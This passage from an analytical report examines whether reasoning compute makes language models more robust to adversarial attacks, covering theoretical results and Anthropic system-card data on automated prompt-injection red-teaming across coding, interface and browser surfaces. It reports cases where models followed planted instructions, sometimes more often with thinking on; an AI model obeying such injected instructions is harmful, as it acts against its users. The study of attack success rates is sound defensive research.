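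Gluch and Goldwasser acknowledge that the developer could also have collected the extra samples in advance and kept them private. The proof shows the value of resources the attacker hasn't seen, regardless of when the defender acquires them. A 2026 version of the work, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, makes a stronger case for inference compute by replacing samples with steps of computation. A developer who trains with S steps and has to commit to a model in advance is always open to attack, but a defender who waits for the attacker's input can answer it correctly with about √S more steps, even if the attacker has used a number of steps proportional to S.

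In that task, the attacker budget that the defence provably withstands grows as the square of the inference compute, an exchange slope of 2. If training compute is included, the slope is about 1, because S must grow too. The theorem supports spending compute after the attack arrives, but only for one artificial task built from encryption and chains of proofs. For classification, the 2026 version shows that no such gap exists.

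### Worst cases and measured curves

Experiments give only upper bounds on the budget an attacker needs, but a guarantee requires a lower bound. Smoothing gives a lower bound on how far an attacker must change the input, and Gluch and Goldwasser prove a lower bound on the attacker's budget for their artificial task. None of these theorems gives such a bound for a language model that reasons about a written rule, so they are compatible with both the slope of about 0.2 for QwQ-32B and the slope of 1.7 for GPT-OSS-20B.

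The filter theorem also doesn't predict how long an attacker will need to break a real system. It would still hold if the testers of Anthropic's newest classifiers had needed ten attempts, or a billion, to find a serious jailbreak.

Sometimes a defender can get a guarantee without extra inference compute. In Zaremba and colleagues' arithmetic tests, the untrusted text was between known markers, so ordinary software could have deleted it before the model read the prompt. No attack inside the markers would then have worked, whatever the attacker's budget. An assistant that has to read a web page to answer its user's question can't delete the untrusted text this way.

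## What do tests of deployed models show?

In Anthropic's 2026 tests of its own models, reasoning had a less consistent effect on prompt injection than in most of the controlled experiments described earlier. It helped several models resist attacks while coding, made little difference for most models operating a graphical interface, and sometimes made attacks in a web browser more successful. Using a newer model or adding separate safeguards usually made a bigger difference than reasoning did.

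The figures come from system cards. Anthropic tests agents separately on each "surface", or type of environment they work in. These include coding, where the agent reads files and tool output, and graphical interfaces, where it looks at a screen and clicks. On both surfaces the attacker is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Anthropic calls reasoning "thinking" and can switch it off. Anthropic's safeguards are mainly detectors that look for planted instructions in what the agent reads.

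The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Each cell gives the rate with thinking, then the rate without it. A dash means no rate was reported.

| Model and date of card | Surface | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Coding | 200 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6%, 85.7% | 57.1%, 64.3% |
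| | Browser | 10 | 2.1%, 2.8% | –, 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview, April | Coding | 200 | 0%, 2.5% | 0%, 0% |
| | Graphical interface | 200 | 21.4%, 14.3% | 21.4%, 14.3% |
| | Browser | 10 | 0.7%, – | 0%, – |
| Opus 4.8, May | Coding | 200 | 57.5%, 95.0% | 37.5%, 65.0% |
| | Graphical interface | 200 | 50.0%, 64.3% | 57.1%, 64.3% |
| | Browser | 10 | 62.8%, 46.5% | 3.9%, 0% |
| Opus 5, July | Coding | 200 | 32.5%, 20.0% | 10.0%, 10.0% |
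| | Graphical interface | 200 | 7.1%, 7.1% | 7.1%, 7.1% |
| | Browser | 10 | 8.5%, 11.6% | 0%, 0% |

The table ends in July, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model was similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two November releases are the same underlying model, and Fable adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards don't target prompt injection, so the two models probably resist it about equally well.

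### The surface and the attacker

The difference between surfaces is largest for Opus 4.6. Shade never succeeded against it in coding, even with 200 attempts per scenario. In the graphical interface, with thinking on and no safeguards, Shade succeeded in 17.8% of attempts and at least once in 11 of the 14 scenarios. VentureBeat cited this difference as a reason for companies to assess each surface separately.

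(VentureBeat describes the 17.8% as the rate for a single attempt. With 14 scenarios, the success rate of first attempts alone would have to be a multiple of 7.1%, so 17.8% must be an average over many attempts. If Shade improves as it goes, its true first attempts probably do worse.)

However, the tests differed in their attackers as well as their surfaces. Attacks on Opus 4.5 with thinking on had a 0% success rate in the older interface test, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan to build a stronger attacker. Against Opus 4.6 without thinking, the old attacker succeeded in 0.29% of attempts and the new one in 20.0%, nearly 70 times as often.

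The coding attacker got a similar upgrade only in May, when Anthropic reported that Shade could no longer find successful attacks on its latest models without extra training. The old attacker had broken none of the coding scenarios against Sonnet 4.6 with thinking on, while the retrained one broke 90% of them. Opus 4.6 isn't in the May results, but its earlier 0% was probably due at least partly to a weak attacker.

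In the browser, Anthropic's automated attacker broke 2.1% of scenarios on Opus 4.6 with thinking. Anthropic then had professional testers look for new attacks on the same model in more complex environments, and they broke 80.4% of them. Those attacks worked on Mythos Preview in only one of 148 environments. A later set, which testers had developed against Opus 4.7, worked on Mythos Preview in 14% of environments, so the first set had apparently missed many of Mythos Preview's weaknesses.

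Mythos Preview's coding result may have the same problem. Its rates in the May card are identical to those in the April card, although Anthropic says it used a new attacker in May. This could be a coincidence, since the rates are close to zero, or Anthropic may have copied the old results into the new table.

Robustness still varies by surface when the comparison is fairer. In July, Anthropic compared four Claude models on the browser test and on a new Gray Swan benchmark, which mixes coding, graphical interfaces and other tools. Sonnet 5 was the least robust of the four on the benchmark, where 5.9% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, but the most robust in the browser, where 0.93% of attempts succeeded. Mythos 5 did well on the benchmark, where 2.6% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, but 29.7% of attempts against it succeeded in the browser. The benchmark could therefore badly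 mislead a company choosing a model to browse the web.

### Thinking on and thinking off

Each cell in the next table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without safeguards, first with thinking off and then with thinking on. Both figures in a cell come from the same test, but rows for different models aren't always comparable because Anthropic changed the attackers.

| Model | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser |
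|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6%, 18.3% | 19.0%, 41.8% | 16.2%, 20.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.7%, 0.3% | 35.4%, 28.0% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0%, 0% | 20.0%, 17.8% | 0.5%, 0.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 45.3%, 12.7% | 14.4%, 12.0% | 47.3%, 50.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.03%, 0% | 0.39%, 0.43% | 3.7%, 5.9% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10.4%, 2.3% | 0.39%, 0.46% | 41.1%, 40.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 17.4%, 7.0% | 6.2%, 7.1% | 17.8%, 31.5% |
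| Sonnet 5 | 0.29%, 0.31% | 6.0%, 2.3% | 1.0%, 0.9% |
| Opus 5 | 0.41%, 0.56% | 0.39%, 0.54% | 4.3%, 3.7% |

Thinking helped most clearly in coding, where it cut the attack success rate by a factor of 2.5 for Opus 4.8, 3.6 for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5 for Opus 4.7. On Opus 4.8 it also reduced the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts from 38 of 40 to 23, a change far too large to be chance. It made no clear difference to Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, which rarely failed in coding anyway.

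In the browser, thinking made Opus 4.8 easier to attack, raising the number of scenarios broken from 60 to 81 of 129. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors if we treat the two runs as separate samples. That would be fairly convincing if this were the only comparison, but it is less convincing because this is the most striking of about two dozen.

Thinking made no real difference for Sonnet 4.6. It raised the share of successful attempts from 47.3% to 50.7% but lowered the number of scenarios broken from 99 to 98. For Mythos Preview, the share of successful attempts rose from 3.7% to 5.9% with thinking, and the number of scenarios broken rose from 14 to 18. The increase in scenarios broken is small enough to be chance, but the increase in successful attempts would matter to a defender if it were real.

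The results with safeguards suggest that Opus 4.8 may not be an isolated case. With safeguards on, thinking raised the number of browser scenarios broken from 39 to 60 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 11 to 16 for Opus 4.7. One possible reason is that some safeguards, as Anthropic explained in February, warn the model about an injection instead of blocking it, and leave the model to respond. A model that thinks for longer has more opportunity to find reasons to ignore the warning. Reading the reasoning in the failed runs would help test this.

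Anthropic doesn't explain the browser result on Opus 4.8. In February it commented on a similar result for Opus 4.6, where thinking raised the success rate of attacks within 100 attempts from 14.8% to 21.7% on an older Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic couldn't investigate the cause because it couldn't see the scenarios or the model's replies. It also said that none of its other tests of Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern, and that thinking had made previous Claude models more robust. The second claim is only partly right. In the same system card, thinking made Sonnet 4.5 easier to attack in both the browser and the graphical interface, and Opus 4.5 slightly easier to attack in the browser.

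Thinking may have helped the browser attacks succeed because it makes an agent better at carrying out complicated instructions, including the attacker's. The early rise in attack success in Zaremba and colleagues' tests seemed to have a similar cause, and it reversed with more reasoning. Anthropic reports no browser results at several reasoning lengths, so we cannot tell whether the same would happen there. A less likely explanation is that testers developed the attacks against a model with thinking on and so kept those that beat thinking. They developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and thinking made no difference to that model.

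Anthropic also doesn't say how many tokens the models used for thinking, so these tests can't provide an exchange slope. Some of the models may have thought very little about the planted text, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about the jailbreak prompts described earlier.

Thinking made little difference on harmful requests with no jailbreak. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response 99.27% of the time with or without thinking, while Mythos Preview did slightly worse with thinking (97.35%) than without it (98.33%). All three models in that test refused fewer harmless requests with thinking on. For Opus 4.6, the refusal rate fell from 0.85% to 0.58%. In a separate automated audit, Anthropic found that turning thinking off, or setting effort to low, made Opus 4.6 more likely to help with harmful requests.

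### Changes between generations

Rates in different system cards often come from different tests, even when the tests have the same name. For example, The Decoder reported in 2025 that the rate for Opus 4.5 was 63% within 100 attempts, but in February 2026 Anthropic gave 16.5% for the same model, benchmark and number of attempts. The model hadn't become any safer, but Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic had stopped reporting attacks in which the user is the attacker.

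The graphical interface test provides the best long-term comparison because its 14 scenarios stayed the same from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, and so did its attacker, as far as the cards show. These results are without safeguards.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, thinking off | Attempts that succeeded, thinking on | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 28.0% | 11 of 14 |
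| Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 17.8% | 11 of 14 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.39% | 0.46% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 6.21% | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | 0.39% | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

The models became much more robust overall, but Opus 4.8 was much easier to attack than Opus 4.7. Anthropic defends a similar decline in robustness in coding as a better balance between robustness and false alarms, because Opus 4.8 less often mistakes harmless content for an attack. That is a legitimate choice, but the reported attack rates don't show how many false alarms Opus 4.8 avoided.

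Success per attempt and success over many attempts can also change by different amounts. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the share of successful attempts fell by more than a third, but a persistent attacker still broke 11 scenarios. In coding with thinking on, attempts succeeded three times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Opus 4.7, but 200 attempts broke 23 scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 24 on Opus 4.7. As with the defences compared earlier, a lower average per attempt may mean only that the easiest scenarios became harder to break.

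Longer reasoning can't explain the improvement in the thinking-off column, since the models wrote no reasoning in those tests. The July card allows a rough comparison of three changes a defender could make, starting from Opus 4.8 with neither thinking nor safeguards. The table shows the factor by which each change alone reduced the share of successful attempts. A figure below 1 means the attack succeeded more often.

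| Change | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn thinking on | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Turn safeguards on | 4.2 | 1.7 | About 220 |
| Switch to Opus 5 | 43 | 16 | 4.1 |

In coding and in the graphical interface, a better model helped more than safeguards or thinking did. In the browser, safeguards helped most. The 220 figure is imprecise because it depends on a single successful attack in 1,290 attempts. It also comes from Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, where an attack has to get past one check on what the agent reads and another on what it is about to do.

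The factors for Opus 5 reflect every change between the two models, including training data, training methods and possibly size, so we can't tell from them which changes mattered. They probably also overstate the improvement, at least in coding and the browser. The coding attacker had practised on earlier models, and the browser attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7, so neither was tailored to weaknesses specific to Opus 5. A new search against Opus 5 itself might find such weaknesses, as one did for Mythos Preview.

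The effect of safeguards is easier to isolate because Anthropic can switch them on and off for the same model. In an earlier Anthropic browser test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against both Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, so the newer model was no more robust on this test. Safeguards of this kind use some inference compute, but the probes described earlier need far less than long reasoning does.

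Safeguards have helped least in the graphical interface. For Opus 4.8, they slightly reduced the share of attempts that succeeded but did not significantly change the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts. Anthropic points out that with thinking on, this number rose from seven to eight because one scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one.

### Comparing developers

Other developers publish much less. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. The test used known attacks on one surface, so neither figure is comparable with Anthropic's rates for adaptive attackers. Google said in its Gemini 3 material that it had taken measures against prompt injection, but gave no attack success rate.

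The new Gray Swan benchmark allows a more direct comparison. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public contest, and Gray Swan built it with the British and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. All the models used extended thinking. Anthropic reports these success rates within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
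| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards, which would tend to understate Claude's lead. The choice of attacks may overstate it. Anthropic selected attacks that had worked on many models, which probably excluded attacks that exploit weaknesses found only in Claude. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. The gap is large enough that Opus 5 is probably more robust against this kind of attack, but a tenfold lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed list of attacks doesn't imply a tenfold lead against someone who targets Opus 5 directly.

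Tests of GPT-5.6 Terra show how much a fixed list of attacks can miss. The benchmark's attacks broke it 30.4% of the time within 15 attempts, while the small attacking model that Yin and colleagues trained succeeded 45.0% of the time within ten at medium effort. The tasks differed, which may account for some of the gap.

### The attacker's unreported budget

Anthropic reports only how many attempts the attacker had, not the compute that Gray Swan used to train Shade, the tokens Shade uses to write an attack, or the hours that professional testers worked. Preparation made the attacker far more successful against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, but an exchange rate measured in attempts would leave out that preparation, which might be most of the attacker's effort.

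Anthropic says its tests deliberately favour the attacker, who can optimise against the exact scenarios and try many times without risking detection. But a real attacker may also get many attempts, because an instruction planted on a popular web page can reach thousands of agents.

In May, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week contest in which experts attacked Opus 4.8 and other models directly, without knowing which model they faced. This avoids the problem of reusing attacks from older models. The Claude models had no extra safeguards. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 and better than Sonnet 4.6, the same order as in most of the automated tests. But each contestant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, and all the Claude models ran at the same high thinking effort. If the contest were repeated at two or three effort levels, with a record of the contestants' hours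 and the tokens used by both sides, it would provide the data for an exchange slope on a deployed model.
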